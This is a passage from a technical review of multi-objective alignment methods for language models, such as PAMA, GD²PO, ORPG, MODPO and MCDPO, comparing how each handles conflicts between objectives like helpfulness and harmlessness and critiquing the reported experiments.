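**PAMA.** *Pareto Multi-Objective Alignment for Language Models* (He and Maghsudi, 2025) applies MGDA's problem to advantages instead of gradients. PAMA finds the weighted average of a response's advantages that is closest to zero. This average is zero if the advantages have mixed signs, and equals the smallest advantage if all are positive. PAMA also sets negative advantages to zero before averaging. Training therefore reinforces a response only if it does better than expected on every objective, using its smallest advantage, and never directly makes a bad response less likely.

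He and Maghsudi prove that PAMA converges to a Pareto-stationary point, but they treat the policy's output as a single number in the proof, so every objective's gradient lies along one line. A real policy assigns probability to many responses, and zero advantage on one of them doesn't rule out an improvement that involves others.

The PAMA paper also emphasises speed, estimating that with 10 objectives and 10 billion parameters, MGDA's combining step takes about 10¹² operations and PAMA's takes 10. That comparison leaves out the rest of training. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, one update of such a model on 100,000 tokens takes 6 × 10¹⁵ operations, thousands of times more than MGDA's step. PAMA's main saving comes from computing one gradient instead of ten.

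In tests with GPT-2, GPT-2 XL and Llama 2 7B, PAMA reached higher rewards than a fixed weighted sum and an approximation of MGDA that takes less compute. Each test paired longer output with one other objective, which was positive sentiment, humour or harmlessness. These are easy tests, because length is easy to increase and may not conflict much with the other objectives. The baselines also kept their negative advantages, so it is unclear whether PAMA's gain came from the minimum or from dropping them.

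**Pareto-Lenient Consensus.** Tan and colleagues do the opposite and shrink the objection. If objective k has a negative advantage while the weighted advantages of the others add up to S ≥ 0, they multiply the negative advantage by

m = 2σ(−S/τ).

With τ = 0.05, one of the values that worked best, m in the example is 0.0007, so the loss of 0.6 in harmlessness has almost no effect and training reinforces the response. The formula depends on how much the other objectives gain but not on how much objective k loses. With two objectives, nearly any response that does clearly better than expected on one of them gets a positive advantage. That may do no harm when the objectives are humour and helpfulness, but it is a strange way to treat safety.

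Tan and colleagues prove that the update doesn't vanish where the ordinary gradients cancel, and that it shrinks towards zero in the long run if the majority's gains run out. In their tests on Anthropic's data with Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3.2 rated the policy 5.71 for helpfulness and 9.28 for harmlessness, compared with 5.18 and 8.87 for GAPO, so the leniency evidently didn't ruin harmlessness. But GAPO was a weak baseline here, since one of the single-objective policies had a higher average (7.13 compared with 7.03). The combined scores for humour and helpfulness also varied unevenly with τ, at 2.72, 1.66, 2.38 and 1.77 for τ = 0.05, 0.5, 1 and 5. An effect of τ alone would probably be smoother, so some of this is likely to be variation between runs.

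**GD²PO.** Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *GD²PO*, standardise each objective's advantages, as GDPO does, and then discard rollouts on which the objectives disagree. The strict version drops any rollout with advantages of opposite sign. A milder version keeps a rollout if enough of its signal survives the addition:

|Σ_k w_k A_k| / Σ_k |w_k A_k| > τ.

Both versions then scale down the updates from prompts that lost many rollouts.

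In the earlier group of four mathematics answers, two were correct and short, one was correct but long, and one was wrong but short. The strict filter drops the last two, so it doesn't penalize the only wrong answer. The milder filter gives the wrong answer a ratio of 0.71 and the long one 0.20, so with τ = 0.5 it keeps the penalty for the wrong answer and drops only the ambiguous case. The strict filter usually did better with two rewards, even though the milder one looks like the better design. In tool calling with rewards for correctness and length, the strict filter raised accuracy over the better of GRPO and GDPO by 1.3 to 1.7 points on three models. The standard deviation over five runs was 1.6 to 5 points, so no single comparison is convincing, but accuracy rose in all three. On helpfulness and safety, the strict filter had the highest average score for both models tested.

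*GPDPO* (2026) recovers some of the information the filter discards by comparing responses in pairs. In the mathematics example, each of the correct, short answers dominates both of the dropped ones, so comparing them is informative even though the dropped answers have mixed advantages. Over the last 50 steps of a 200-step run, the average correctness reward was 1.63 with GPDPO, 1.42 with GRPO and 1.40 with GD²PO. One run is weak evidence, but it suggests that discarding mixed rollouts can lose useful information.

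### ORPG

*ORPG* (Fang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) again uses full gradients. Its method, objective-wise reconciled policy gradient, gives each reward its own clipped loss, computes a gradient for each, and handles agreement between gradients differently from conflict.

Even when the gradients agree, one may be much longer than the other and dominate the sum. ORPG builds a reference direction by replacing each gradient's length with its square root, so a ratio of 4 to 1 becomes 2 to 1. It then mixes this reference with the plain sum, giving the reference a share of 0.25 times the cosine between the gradients. The result keeps the length of the plain sum. With a length ratio of 4 and a cosine of 0.6, this correction turns the update by only about one degree.

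If the gradients conflict and the objectives have equal standing, ORPG uses PCGrad's projection. If one objective has priority, ORPG leaves its gradient g_p alone and projects only the secondary gradient g_a:

update = g_p + g_a − (g_p · g_a / ‖g_p‖²) g_p.

To first order, the primary objective then improves at the same rate as it would if optimised alone. In the two-parameter example, with harmlessness as the primary objective, this gives (0.5, 2.5). The guarantee holds only for the batch that produced the gradients, and only before the optimiser rescales the step.

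Mao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Better Spur Should Start From Each Objective*, extend priorities to several objectives in online shopping. They build perpendicular directions from the gradients in order of priority, then write the sum of the gradients as a combination of those directions. As written, their equations leave the sum unchanged at this step, because it already lies in the space that the directions span. Any effect on the update must therefore come from the next step, which limits the size of the update in each direction.

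ORPG needs a separate backward pass for each objective and enough memory to hold two full gradients. Combining the gradients takes little compute because the weights depend only on their lengths and inner product. The default mathematics run of 100 steps took about 22 hours on eight H200 GPUs. Policy updates took 474 of the 789 seconds per step.

Fang and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. These are the average scores for helpfulness and harmlessness on three sets of prompts:

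| Method | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 5.11 | 6.41 |
| GDPO | 5.17 | 6.44 |
| GD²PO | 5.17 | 6.46 |
| Plain sum of separate gradients | 5.19 | 6.70 |
| PCGrad projection only | 5.21 | 6.71 |
| Correction for agreeing gradients only | 5.56 | 6.86 |
| ORPG | 5.59 | 6.90 |

The plain sum already beats GRPO by 0.28 on harmlessness. It has no rule for reconciling gradients, so that gain must come from how the method scales and clips the advantages. Most of the remaining gain comes from the correction for agreeing gradients. This is surprising because the correction turns the gradient by only about a degree, though small turns can add up over hundreds of updates.

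Part of the improvement may be over-optimisation, because these runs used the same reward models for training and testing and had no KL penalty. The standard deviation of average helpfulness over ORPG's three runs is only 0.0004, compared with 0.07 for the plain sum. One of the three test sets has 512 prompts with a single sampled answer each, and sampling alone would normally cause more variation than 0.0004, so the trained policy may have nearly stopped varying its answers.

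In mathematics, correctness had priority over a reward for staying within 4,000 tokens. The table gives averages over five benchmarks, with answers limited to 8,192 tokens in the first two columns.

| Method | Accuracy | Average length | Accuracy with a 2,048-token limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 65.5% | 3,165 | 43.8% |
| GRPO | 60.7% | 1,568 | 51.1% |
| GDPO | 59.4% | 1,392 | 51.9% |
| GD²PO | 60.3% | 1,456 | 52.3% |
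| Plain sum of separate gradients | 66.0% | 2,400 | – |
| ORPG | 66.7% | 2,554 | 47.0% |

ORPG is the most accurate at the full limit, and its answers are shorter than the untrained model's. But they are 63 per cent longer than GRPO's, and at the tight limit all three trained baselines are more accurate than ORPG. These results mostly reflect a different trade-off between accuracy and length.

Simply summing the gradients scores within 0.6 points of ORPG, so reconciling them explains little of the lead over the baselines. The lead more likely comes from how both versions compute the length advantage. They compare lengths only among correct answers and give wrong answers no length advantage, which works much like a gate. GRPO and GDPO would need the same rule for a fair test of ORPG's own contribution.

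### How common conflict is

Projection helps only if gradients conflict, and few papers measure whether they do. Fang and colleagues recorded the cosine between the helpfulness and harmlessness gradients throughout training.

| Steps | Plain sum of gradients | ORPG |
|---|---|---|
| 1–33 | 0.69 | 0.66 |
| 34–66 | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| 67–100 | 0.52 | 0.27 |

The gradients did not conflict in any recorded update with the plain sum or with PCGrad's projection alone. The projection was therefore never used and the two runs followed the same rule, so the small difference between their scores is variation between runs. Under ORPG, conflict appeared only in the last third of training, in 19 per cent of updates, after the policy had improved substantially on both objectives. This fits the idea that conflict begins near the Pareto front, where the policy can no longer improve on one objective without getting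 worse on the other.

GD²PO's results seem to contradict this, because Liu and colleagues found persistent disagreement between helpfulness and harmlessness. But they measured disagreement by counting rollouts whose advantages differed in sign, which can be common even when the objectives' gradients point in similar directions. Suppose four rollouts have advantages of (2, 2), (−2, −2), (0.5, −0.5) and (−0.5, 0.5) on two objectives. The signs differ for half of them. If the gradients of the rollouts' log-probabilities are perpendicular and equally long, the cosine between the two objectives' gradients is still 7.5/8.5, or about 0.88, because the advantages are much larger for the rollouts whose signs match.

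The low rate of conflict may not hold elsewhere. Fang and colleagues trained on prompts from Alpaca, which are mostly ordinary instructions, where a better answer can easily be more helpful without being more harmful. The two objectives would conflict more directly on requests for dangerous information. In mathematics, where a shorter answer leaves less room to work through the problem, removing the projection from ORPG lowered accuracy by 1.2 points, but adding it to the plain sum raised accuracy by only 0.1.

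## Vector signals in preference-pair training

Methods that compare gradients or advantages need a score for every objective on every rollout. DPO needs only one winner per pair, but a reward vector may not determine a winner. In the locked-car example, the full explanation (A) beats the refusal (C) on helpfulness but loses to it on harmlessness. Developers can handle such a pair in several ways:

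| Option | What the pair contributes to training |
|---|---|
| Label it by a weighted sum | One winner, which depends on the weights |
| Drop it | Nothing |
| Add one loss per objective | A target ratio between A and C, set by the weights |
| Use one objective's label and the other's score | A push towards the labelled winner, adjusted for the other score |
| Give each objective its own output layer | Opposite pushes in two separate layers |
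| Give the model the pattern of wins as an input | A wins under one input and C under the opposite input |

### Conflicting pairs

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improvement Towards Pareto Optimality*, counted conflicts between objectives in two preference datasets. In BeaverTails, which contains safety-related questions, helpfulness and harmlessness favoured different responses in 53.8 per cent of pairs. In HelpSteer, the share of pairs with at least one disagreement rose from 11.9 per cent with three objectives to 17.9 per cent with five.

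Labelling pairs by a weighted sum of the scores reduces training to ordinary DPO. With a weight of 0.6 on helpfulness, A scores 0.58 and C scores 0.42, so A wins. With a weight of 0.4, C wins. The label omits the margin, so it contains less information than the scalar totals it came from. Changing the weights requires new labels and another training run.

Dropping the conflicting pairs works only with a few objectives. If each of 15 objectives picked the better response by an independent coin flip, all 15 would agree on about one pair in 16,000. Real objectives overlap, so they agree more often, but *STAGE* (2026) reports that strict filtering across 15 objectives left fewer than 2,000 training examples, after sampling 16 responses to each of 20,000 prompts. *Multi-Objective Preference Optimization* (2025) notes that the remaining pairs contain no information about trade-offs, so a model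 can't learn from them where the rest of the Pareto front lies.

Li and colleagues trained on subsets of equal size in which 0, 30, 60 or 90 per cent of the pairs conflicted, and found that more conflicts led to worse trade-offs. At 90 per cent, DPO soups, which trains one model per objective and averages their parameters, barely improved on the starting model. The two sets of labels were then nearly opposite, so averaging cancelled most of the training. The drawback of fewer conflicts was that changing the weights moved the results over a narrower range.

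Because the subsets had equal sizes, every extra conflicting pair replaced an agreeing one, so the experiment doesn't show that conflicting pairs are harmful in themselves. Any harm may have come from having fewer pairs in which one response is better on both objectives, since conflicting pairs only show the policy how to trade one objective for the other.

Their remedy, SIPO, tries to create pairs in which the same response is better on every objective. For each conflict, the model writes a third response, reviews it and revises it. SIPO keeps the new response if it outscores both originals on every objective, then trains the model to prefer it to both. On BeaverTails, this raised the average helpfulness and harmlessness scores by 2.1 and 3.0 over the baselines. But the filter scores responses with rewards implied by the trained models, and it isn't fully reliable. The new BeaverTails responses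 were on average 0.4 points less helpful than the originals that had won on helpfulness.

### Adding the losses

A developer can also keep every label, compute a DPO loss for each objective and add the losses with weights. Let u be β times the amount by which training has raised the log-probability of A relative to C. If A wins on an objective with weight w and C wins on the other, the pair's loss is

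−w log σ(u) − (1 − w) log σ(−u).

This loss is smallest when σ(u) = w. With equal weights, the minimum is at u = 0, so the pair trains the policy to keep the reference model's probability ratio between A and C. Ordinary DPO gives the same loss if its soft label sets the probability that A wins to w, so the vector is again reduced to one number per pair.

Adding the losses for separate objectives gives strong preferences less weight than they should have, because it averages preference probabilities instead of rewards. Suppose response A leads response C by 4 on helpfulness, and C leads A by 1 on harmlessness, in Bradley–Terry units. With equal weights, a weighted sum of the rewards puts A ahead by 1.5. People prefer A for helpfulness 98 per cent of the time and for harmlessness 27 per cent of the time, so adding the losses gives an average of about 63 per cent, which corresponds to a lead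 of only 0.51.

*Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (2026) also computes one preference loss per objective, but combines their gradients with a conflict-averse rule related to gradient projection.

### MODPO

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment*, found a loss whose optimum does match the weighted sum. Their method, multi-objective direct preference optimisation (MODPO), uses comparisons for one objective, k, and numerical scores for the others. The derivation starts from the best policy for a weighted sum with a KL penalty, which satisfies

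Σ_j w_j r_j(x, y) = β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x).

Solving for the objective that has comparisons gives

r_k(x, y) = (1/w_k) · [β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x) − Σ_{j≠k} w_j r_j(x, y)].

The comparisons depend only on differences in r_k, so Z(x) cancels as it does in DPO. Write d for the log-ratio log(π/π_ref) of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one. The loss is then

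−log σ(β·d / w_k − m), where m = (1/w_k) · Σ_{j≠k} w_j (r_j(x, y_w) − r_j(x, y_l)).

The margin m measures how much better the preferred response is on the other objectives. With weights of 0.5 and 0.5, it is simply the difference in the other score, and the loss becomes −log σ(2βd − m). At the start of training d is zero, and the strength of the push towards the preferred response is proportional to σ(m):

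| Preferred response on the other objective | Margin | Relative push |
|---|---|---|
| Worse by 2 | −2 | 0.12 |
| Equal | 0 | 0.50 |
| Better by 2 | +2 | 0.88 |

Subtracting a response's bonus for being better means the policy has to favour that response more strongly before the loss becomes small.

A margin can weaken the push from a label but never reverse it, so a reversal has to come from labels that favour the other response. Suppose a response leads by 1 on helpfulness and trails by 2 on harmlessness, with each weighted 0.5. The weighted sum is −0.5, so training should make this response less likely relative to the other. People prefer it for helpfulness 73 per cent of the time, and each of those labels pushes it up with a strength of 0.12. The other 27 per cent of labels each push it down with a strength of 0.88, so the net push is about −0.15. But datasets usually have only one label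 per pair, so in practice the correction depends on opposing labels for similar pairs.

Zhou and colleagues prove that MODPO has the same optimum as RLHF on the weighted sum, so the vector changes the training procedure but not its optimum. The weights have their intended meaning only if the other scores are in the same log-odds units as the comparisons, so a rating from 0 to 4 would need to be converted first.

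The method works even without real comparisons. A developer can label pairs at random and put every objective into the margin. Random labels imply no reward difference between the responses, so the margin scores determine the result.

In tests with 7-billion-parameter models on BeaverTails, MODPO traded off helpfulness and harmlessness at least as well as RLHF on a weighted sum of rewards, and better than DPO soups or adding the losses together. RLHF was slightly ahead on harmlessness, perhaps because refusals turn up quickly in sampling. Training one model took 4.0 GPU hours with MODPO and 13.8 with RLHF. On long answers to factual questions, MODPO did better than RLHF and took 9.4 hours instead of 34.0. However, the same reward models were used in that test to guide the training and score the results.

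### When one model can improve on both

Tsoi and Dönmez (2026), in *Which Objectives Need a Dial?*, asked whether a developer can predict before training if MODPO will improve two objectives together. They paired helpfulness with other objectives from HelpSteer's human ratings and UltraFeedback's GPT-4 ratings. The two predictors were the share of conflicting pairs and the correlation between the two scores on the reference model's responses. ArmoRM scored the responses before and after training.

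| Second objective | Conflicting pairs | Correlation | Weights at which both improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer: correctness | 2.7% | 0.98 | All |
| HelpSteer: coherence | 6.7% | 0.91 | All |
| HelpSteer: complexity | 20.2% | 0.10 | Two of five |
| HelpSteer: longer answers | 22.6% | −0.16 | One |
| HelpSteer: shorter answers | 77.4% | 0.16 | None |
| UltraFeedback: instruction-following | 16.4% | 0.88 | None |
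| UltraFeedback: honesty | 18.1% | 0.85 | None |
| UltraFeedback: truthfulness | 19.2% | 0.81 | None |

The predictors worked on HelpSteer. Their clearest success was on correctness, which was also the easiest case because correctness nearly duplicates helpfulness in that family of datasets. Tsoi and Dönmez flipped the sign of the margin to train for shorter answers. Raising the weight on helpfulness then shifted the preference from short answers to helpful ones.

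On UltraFeedback, the second objective got worse at every weight, despite the high correlations. The trained models had begun to write very long, repetitive text, up to about 970 words on average. Tsoi and Dönmez generated the answers again with a penalty on repetition, which made the answers 59 per cent shorter and raised both scores by 0.10 to 0.15. The apparent conflict came at least partly from how the models generated text. The study trained one model per setting and used ArmoRM for every score, so it is hard to conclude more.

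### MAHALO's step-level scores

MODPO trains a separate model for each set of weights. In *Simultaneous Multi-objective Alignment Across Verifiable and Non-verifiable Rewards*, Shen, Xia and colleagues (2026) train one model with a separate output layer for each objective. They call this method multi-action-head DPO. Their framework, MAHALO, combines it with process reward models, which score a response one step at a time.

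The way to label a step depends on what a developer can check:

- **Correct mathematics.** From each step, the model finishes the solution five times. The label is an existing process reward model's score for the step plus γ^(n−t) for each correct final answer, averaged over the five attempts, where n − t is the number of steps remaining and γ is 0.9. If the step scores 0.8 and three of five attempts are correct after five more steps, the label is 0.8 + 0.59 × 0.6, or about 1.15.
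- **Engaging mathematics.** The model finishes the solution eight times, and an AI judge marks each result as engaging or not. A step counts as engaging if more than four results do. The judge agreed with people on 75.8 per cent of 200 solutions.
- **Tutoring.** Finishing a conversation would require a student, so a judge labels the conversation so far. On 80 test dialogues, its engagement verdicts matched students' own survey ratings 66 per cent of the time.
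- **Human values.** Answers to general questions have no clear steps. Bradley–Terry reward models trained on whole responses score the partial ones.

Step-level scores play a smaller part in training than the framework's description suggests. The mathematics pairs come from checking final answers and from a judge that reads whole solutions, and the human-values pairs come from UltraFeedback's ratings. Only the tutoring pairs come from process reward models. The step-level scores mainly guide search at inference time.

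### One output head per objective

A language model's last layer, or head, turns the hidden state h into a score, called a logit, for every possible next token. In multi-action-head DPO, each objective i has its own head W_i, which produces the logits z_i = W_iᵀh. All objectives share the rest of the network, called the backbone. Each head starts as a copy of the original head plus a little random noise.

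Each objective has its own set of preference pairs, and training routes each pair to the matching head. With L_i for the DPO loss computed through head i, the total is

L = Σ_i α_i · (average of L_i over objective i's pairs in the batch),

where the α_i are training weights, equal in these experiments. Head i receives gradients only from L_i. The backbone receives Σ_i α_i ∇L_i, the weighted sum of all of them.

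The reward is therefore a vector in a limited sense. Each objective has its own dataset, loss and head, so a response doesn't need a score on every objective, which GDPO requires. But the objectives share a backbone that trains on a weighted sum of their losses, so conflicting preferences can still cancel there. If both heads are trained on A and C with opposite labels, their gradients on the backbone nearly cancel at first because the heads are nearly identical. The backbone can't learn much from the pair until the heads differ more.

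*Explaining and Breaking the Safety-Helpfulness Ceiling via Preference Dimensional Expansion* (2026) points out that separate safety and helpfulness datasets also lack joint supervision, meaning examples judged on both objectives at once. A model can then learn stock refusals from the safety pairs and become less helpful. Giving each objective its own head doesn't supply the missing examples.

When the model is in use, a developer chooses one head or mixes their logits with weights w_i that sum to one:

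π(next token) = softmax(Σ_i w_i z_i).

Because every head is a linear layer applied to the same hidden state, mixing the logits is equivalent to averaging the head matrices. The method therefore merges parameters only in the last layer. If each head were the optimal policy for its own objective, the mixture would also be optimal for the weighted sum of objectives when responses are one token long. For longer responses, the mixture would be only approximately optimal, because softmax renormalises the probabilities at every token.

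### Results on mathematics, tutoring and human values

Shen and colleagues compared the heads with MODPO and with ordinary DPO on the pooled pairs. They used a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters for mathematics and tutoring.

| Training | Mathematics: correct | Mathematics: engaging | Tutoring: accurate | Tutoring: engaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 71.1% | 50.1% | 65.6% | 32.2% |
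| DPO, pooled pairs | 72.5% | 71.6% | 70.4% | 44.6% |
| MODPO | 72.8% | 73.7% | 70.5% | 36.0% |
| Accuracy head | 73.5% | 86.7% | 70.1% | 44.5% |
| Engagement head | 72.7% | 88.4% | 69.5% | 44.8% |
| Equal mixture | 72.5% | 87.3% | 68.9% | 45.1% |

The large gain is in engaging mathematics. But the accuracy head scores nearly as high there as the engagement head, even though its own preference pairs concern only correct answers. Most of the gain must therefore be in the shared backbone. In tutoring, the heads did no better overall than ordinary DPO.

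The human values experiment used an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model and three objectives from UltraFeedback. The table includes PPO trained on an equally weighted sum of the three normalised rewards.

| Training | Helpful | Honest | Truthful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.580 | 0.304 | 0.189 |
| DPO, pooled pairs | 0.604 | 0.306 | 0.201 |
| MODPO | 0.618 | 0.348 | 0.233 |
| PPO on the sum | 0.676 | 0.292 | 0.146 |
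| Helpful head | 0.631 | 0.347 | 0.224 |
| Honest head | 0.626 | 0.352 | 0.230 |
| Truthful head | 0.626 | 0.346 | 0.229 |
| Equal mixture | 0.639 | 0.369 | 0.248 |

The three heads hardly differ, so switching between them changes little. The mixture beats every head on every objective, including the head trained for that objective, so these results don't show a trade-off between objectives. The mixture may do better because averaging cancels some of the random noise added to the heads at the start. Mixing three heads trained on the same objective would test this explanation.

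The PPO-trained model was the most helpful but was less honest and less truthful than the untrained model. Shen and colleagues take this as a sign that separate preference information balances the objectives better than a single scalar reward. However, PPO also did worse on the equally weighted average of the three scores, with 0.372 against 0.418 for the mixture of heads. The normalisation may have given helpfulness too much influence, or the run may have been poorly tuned, so the comparison doesn't show a limit of scalar rewards.

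Shen and colleagues also trained on 7,500 pairs for which helpfulness and honesty favoured different responses:

| Training on conflicting pairs | Helpful | Honest |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.580 | 0.304 |
| DPO, pooled pairs | 0.340 | 0.073 |
| MODPO | 0.613 | 0.339 |
| DPO soup | 0.607 | 0.350 |
| Helpful head | 0.620 | 0.350 |
| Honest head | 0.605 | 0.360 |
| Equal mixture | 0.612 | 0.353 |

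Here the heads trade off as expected, and the mixture falls between them. Ordinary DPO collapsed, which looks like a training failure, since contradictory labels should cancel and leave the policy close to the reference model. MODPO and the soup are more informative baselines. On each objective, the best head beats the better of these two by only about one point.

A model with five heads, covering the mathematics and human-values objectives together, scored higher than the untrained model on all five objectives. The score for engaging mathematics rose from 50.1 to 85.9 per cent, while the helpfulness and honesty scores each rose by less than 0.01.

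The overhead is small. Generating a response took 13 per cent longer with two heads than with one and used 7 per cent more memory, about one gigabyte. A developer who settles on fixed weights could avoid this overhead by averaging the head matrices beforehand.

### Search with the process reward models

MAHALO's search generates five candidates for each step and keeps the one that a process reward model scores highest. On mathematics, using this search to guide the untrained model towards accuracy raised the share of correct answers from 68.5 to 79.9 per cent, much more than any training method did, but lowered engagement from 51.3 to 45.5 per cent. The same search applied to the trained heads reached 80.0 per cent correct and 85.5 per cent engaging. The benefit for tutoring is unclear because the paper gives two accuracy figures for the engagement-guided search, 71.2 per cent in the main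 text and 65.1 per cent in the appendix.

The scores for human values need particular care because they come from reward models trained on UltraFeedback, which also supplied the training pairs, and the same reward models apparently guided the search. With guidance for honesty, the honesty score of the mixed heads rose from 0.369 to 0.520, but choosing the highest-scoring candidates would raise a reward model's score even if that model measured honesty poorly.

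Shen and colleagues checked only the engagement scores for mathematics against other judges. On 100 problems, the original judge rated 46 per cent of the untrained model's solutions as engaging and 85 per cent of the mixed heads' solutions. By majority vote, three people put the figures at 64 and 87 per cent. In a larger test, GPT-4o's figures were 84.2 and 96.8 per cent. Engagement rose in every case, but by 39 points with the original judge, 23 with people and 13 with GPT-4o.

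### MCDPO: the pattern of wins as an input

*Multi-dimensional Preference Alignment by Conditioning Reward Itself* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) introduces MCDPO, a method for diffusion models, which generate an image by gradually removing noise. MCDPO keeps every objective in one model without separate heads. Each pair of images has a vector γ with one entry per objective: +1 if the first image wins, −1 if it loses and 0 for a tie. The model receives γ as an extra input.

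Applied to the locked-car pair, with helpfulness first, the method would train the model to prefer A to C when the input is (+1, −1) and C to A when it is (−1, +1). The loss is the sum of two DPO losses, one for each order:

−log σ(β log(π(A|x, γ) / π_ref(A|x)) − β log(π(C|x, γ) / π_ref(C|x)))
−log σ(β log(π(C|x, −γ) / π_ref(C|x)) − β log(π(A|x, −γ) / π_ref(A|x))).

The two terms would push a model that ignored γ in opposite directions, so the model can reduce the loss only by using γ. After training, the developer asks the model for a win on every objective. Some online versions of DPO put the weights in the prompt instead.

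Jang and colleagues argue that the implied reward under each input is Σ_i w_i γ_i r_i, up to a constant. When every entry of γ is +1, this is a weighted sum, so the vector would matter mainly because it lets conflicting pairs contribute. But the loss contains no weights, and the winner is always the same for a given γ, so the data don't determine how much each objective counts in the final policy.

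Without a further correction, the easiest objective tends to dominate. Jang and colleagues correct for this by randomly setting entries of γ to zero during training. Without this step, the trained model's images beat the original model's 96.0 per cent of the time on an automatic aesthetic score, but only 49.2 per cent of the time on CLIP, which measures how well an image matches its prompt. With it, they won 91.8 per cent of the time on the aesthetic score and 57.6 per cent on CLIP.

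In one comparison, every method trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on the same amount of data, 18 per cent of a dataset of about a million pairs. The five objectives were a human preference and four automatic scores. The table gives each method's average win rate against the original model on six automatic measures, where 50 per cent means no improvement.

| Training | Average win rate |
|---|---|
| DPO, random pairs | 66.7% |
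| DPO, agreeing pairs only | 78.7% |
| MCDPO, random pairs | 81.1% |
| DPO, conflicting pairs only | 59.0% |
| MCDPO, conflicting pairs only | 77.0% |

The last two rows are the best evidence that the extra input helps. MCDPO learned from pairs that taught DPO very little, even though that training data never included the request for a win on every objective. With the same amount of training data, dropping the conflicting pairs came within 2.4 points of MCDPO and gave a better match to the prompt (62.8 per cent on CLIP). Filtering left enough data with five objectives and a million pairs, but it wouldn't with 15 objectives and a smaller dataset.

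Besides its loss, MCDPO also had the advantages of added network modules, a supervised stage before preference training, and sampling that steers away from the input for losing on every objective. Four of the six measures had also supplied training labels. MCDPO beat filtered DPO by 3.7 and 0.1 points on the other two. Using the method for text would raise a problem that matters less for images. A language model would learn to respond to the input (+1, −1) by being as helpful and as harmful as it can, and anyone who could set the input could request that behavior.

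## Models whose trade-off can be set at use

A developer who trains a model on a weighted sum has to retrain it to change the weights. With weights in steps of 0.1, there are 11 settings for two objectives, 66 for three and 1,001 for five, so training a model for each soon becomes impractical. Several methods let someone choose the weights after training. A developer can give the model the weights as an input, average the parameters of models each trained on one objective, or combine those models' predictions during generation. All of these need separate scores or separately trained models, because a total computed with one set of weights can't be converted into the total for another.

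### Weights as an input

A weight-conditioned policy π(y|x, w) receives the weights w along with the prompt x. Training draws the weights from a distribution p and maximises

E_{w∼p} E[w · **r**(x, y)],

where the inner average is over prompts and the policy's responses at those weights. For any one prompt and setting, the reward is still a single number. The vector matters because the same scored responses can teach different behaviour at different settings. The locked-car responses, for example, teach the model to explain in full when helpfulness has most of the weight and to refuse when harmlessness does.

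Directional Preference Alignment, the method that Wang and colleagues built on their scores for helpfulness and verbosity, trains the policy in a loop:

1. Draw a prompt and a direction, such as (0.8, −0.6), and write the direction into the system prompt.
2. Sample 16 responses from the current model.
3. Keep the response with the highest weighted sum of scores.
4. Fine-tune a model to produce the kept responses when given the same prompts and directions.

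A direction is a set of weights whose squares sum to one. Wang and colleagues sampled directions only between (1, 0) and (0.71, −0.71), so helpfulness always counted for at least as much as brevity. They ran four rounds of about 60 GPU hours each. By their reward model's scores, every round improved the whole range of trade-offs, and the final model beat a DPO model that had the same starting point and dataset. The final model was only competitive with DPO when GPT-4-turbo was the judge.

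Rewards-in-Context, a method from 2024, puts target scores in the prompt instead of weights. Supervised fine-tuning teaches the model to write responses that match those scores, and a formula later converts a user's weights into targets. The formula requires the range of each reward, and a target may be impossible to reach. Wang and colleagues raise the problem of unreachable targets for SteerLM, an earlier method of the same kind. A user might ask SteerLM to summarise *Romeo and Juliet* with a helpfulness of 10 and a verbosity of 1. No summary could achieve both, so the model's answer would be hard to predict. Weights don't have this problem, because some response always has the highest weighted score.

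*Robust Multi-Objective Preference Alignment with Online DPO* (Gupta, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) introduced MO-ODPO. During training, the method draws a set of weights, adds a line such as "Helpfulness: 0.8, Harmlessness: 0.2" to the prompt and samples two responses. The response with the higher weighted total reward becomes the winner in an ordinary DPO loss. Each reward is rescaled to roughly 0 to 1 so that the objective with the widest spread doesn't decide most of the labels. On Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data and on summaries of Reddit posts, MO-ODPO reached better trade-offs than Rewards-in-Context. On the summaries, Rewards-in-Context covered a wide range of trade-offs early in training but later stopped improving.

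*One Model for All* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduced Multi-Objective Control (MOC), which trains with PPO on the weighted sum plus a penalty. Once the distance between the average reward vector and the weights passes a threshold, the penalty grows with the square of that distance. The weights therefore also serve as target scores, which is an odd choice. If a user asks for (0.8, 0.2) and the policy already averages 0.9 on both objectives, the penalty pushes both scores down, the second more than the first. The weighted sum pushes them back up, and a version of MGDA's rule balances the weighted sum against the penalty at each step. He, Yang and colleagues defend the idea by arguing that a higher reward isn't always better when the goal is control.

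A model can also largely ignore the weights in its prompt. Xie, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Exploration and Preference Optimization via Mutual Information*, found that MO-ODPO's responses at different settings had heavily overlapping scores. Their method, MI-EPO, adds a loss that compares a response's probability under the weights that produced it with its probability under other, randomly drawn weights, and lowers the probability under the other weights. On safety data, this cut the spread of scores at a given setting from 0.62 to 0.29 and raised the hypervolume from 1.54 to 2.70. On Anthropic's dialogues, the improvements were much smaller (0.57 to 0.52 and 1.68 to 1.98). The extra loss doesn't use the rewards, so a policy could reduce it by giving each setting a recognisable style without improving the responses. The loss also pushes apart the responses at settings as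 close as 0.50 and 0.51, where the best response is usually the same.

### Which weights to train on

Because the settings share parameters, the distribution of training weights matters even if it covers every setting. Training can improve common settings at the expense of rare ones. Suppose 10 per cent of the drawn weights fall in one region. A change that lowers the score by 1 in that region and raises it by 1 everywhere else increases the average by 0.8, so training favours it.

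Gupta and colleagues drew their weights from a Dirichlet distribution, whose parameter α controls how evenly the weights are spread. An α of 1 makes all settings equally likely, while lower values make extreme weights more likely and higher values make balanced weights more likely. With a low α on Anthropic's data, the policy learned to be either helpful or harmless but couldn't balance the two. With a high α on the summaries, its answers clustered around a single trade-off. After trying several values, the researchers found that 1.0 and 0.7 worked best.

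MAESTRO adjusts the distribution during training. Lee, Cho and Park (2026), in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, set up a contest in which the policy maximises the average weighted reward while the Dirichlet parameters change to minimise it:

max_π min_α E_{w∼Dir(α)} E[w · **r**(x, y)].
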